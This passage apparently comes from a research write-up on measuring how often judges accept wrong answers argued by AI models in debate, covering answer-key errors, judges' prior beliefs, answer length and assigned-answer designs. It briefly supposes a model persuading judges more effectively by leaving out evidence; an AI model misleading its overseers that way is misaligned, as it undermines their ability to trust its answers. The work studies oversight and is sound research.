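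Errors in the answer key could even make the false positive rate appear to rise as models improve. Suppose the key is wrong for 20 of 1,000 two-choice questions, and people always accept 80% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones. For a model that is right half the time, the key marks 500 answers as wrong, but 10 of these are correct. The measured false positive rate is about 41%. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the key marks only 68 answers as wrong, but 19 of these are correct. The measured rate is about 51%, although neither the judges nor the model's persuasiveness has changed. Experts would therefore have to recheck every answer that the key marks as wrong, particularly those from the best models.

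Judges' prior knowledge can hide an effect as well as imitate one. Carro and colleagues asked people what they believed before the debate and balanced the groups so that about half started with a false belief. They also instructed AI judges to hold either a true or a false belief about each topic. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, average accuracy was 52% before a debate and 51% after. But accuracy rose from 91% to 93% among judges given the true belief and fell from 13% to 8% among those given the false one. Debate had pushed both groups further towards what they already believed, which the average hid because their accuracy moved in opposite directions.

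Answer length could also produce a misleading trend if newer models write more and judges are more likely to believe long answers. Carro and colleagues limited debaters to 100 words per turn, which makes arguments easier to compare but has the same drawback as the word limits on critics in training. The study could instead give some judges answers of natural length and others shortened versions.

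Finally, researchers could get as many wrong answers as they need by telling models which ones to defend. But a model might defend an assigned answer less convincingly than one of its own mistakes, or more convincingly if it can identify which evidence to leave out. To find out, researchers could take questions that one model gets wrong and have an equally capable model that answers them correctly defend the same mistakes. If judges accept both versions equally often, assigned answers could replace natural mistakes in the rest of the study, which would then need far fewer questions.
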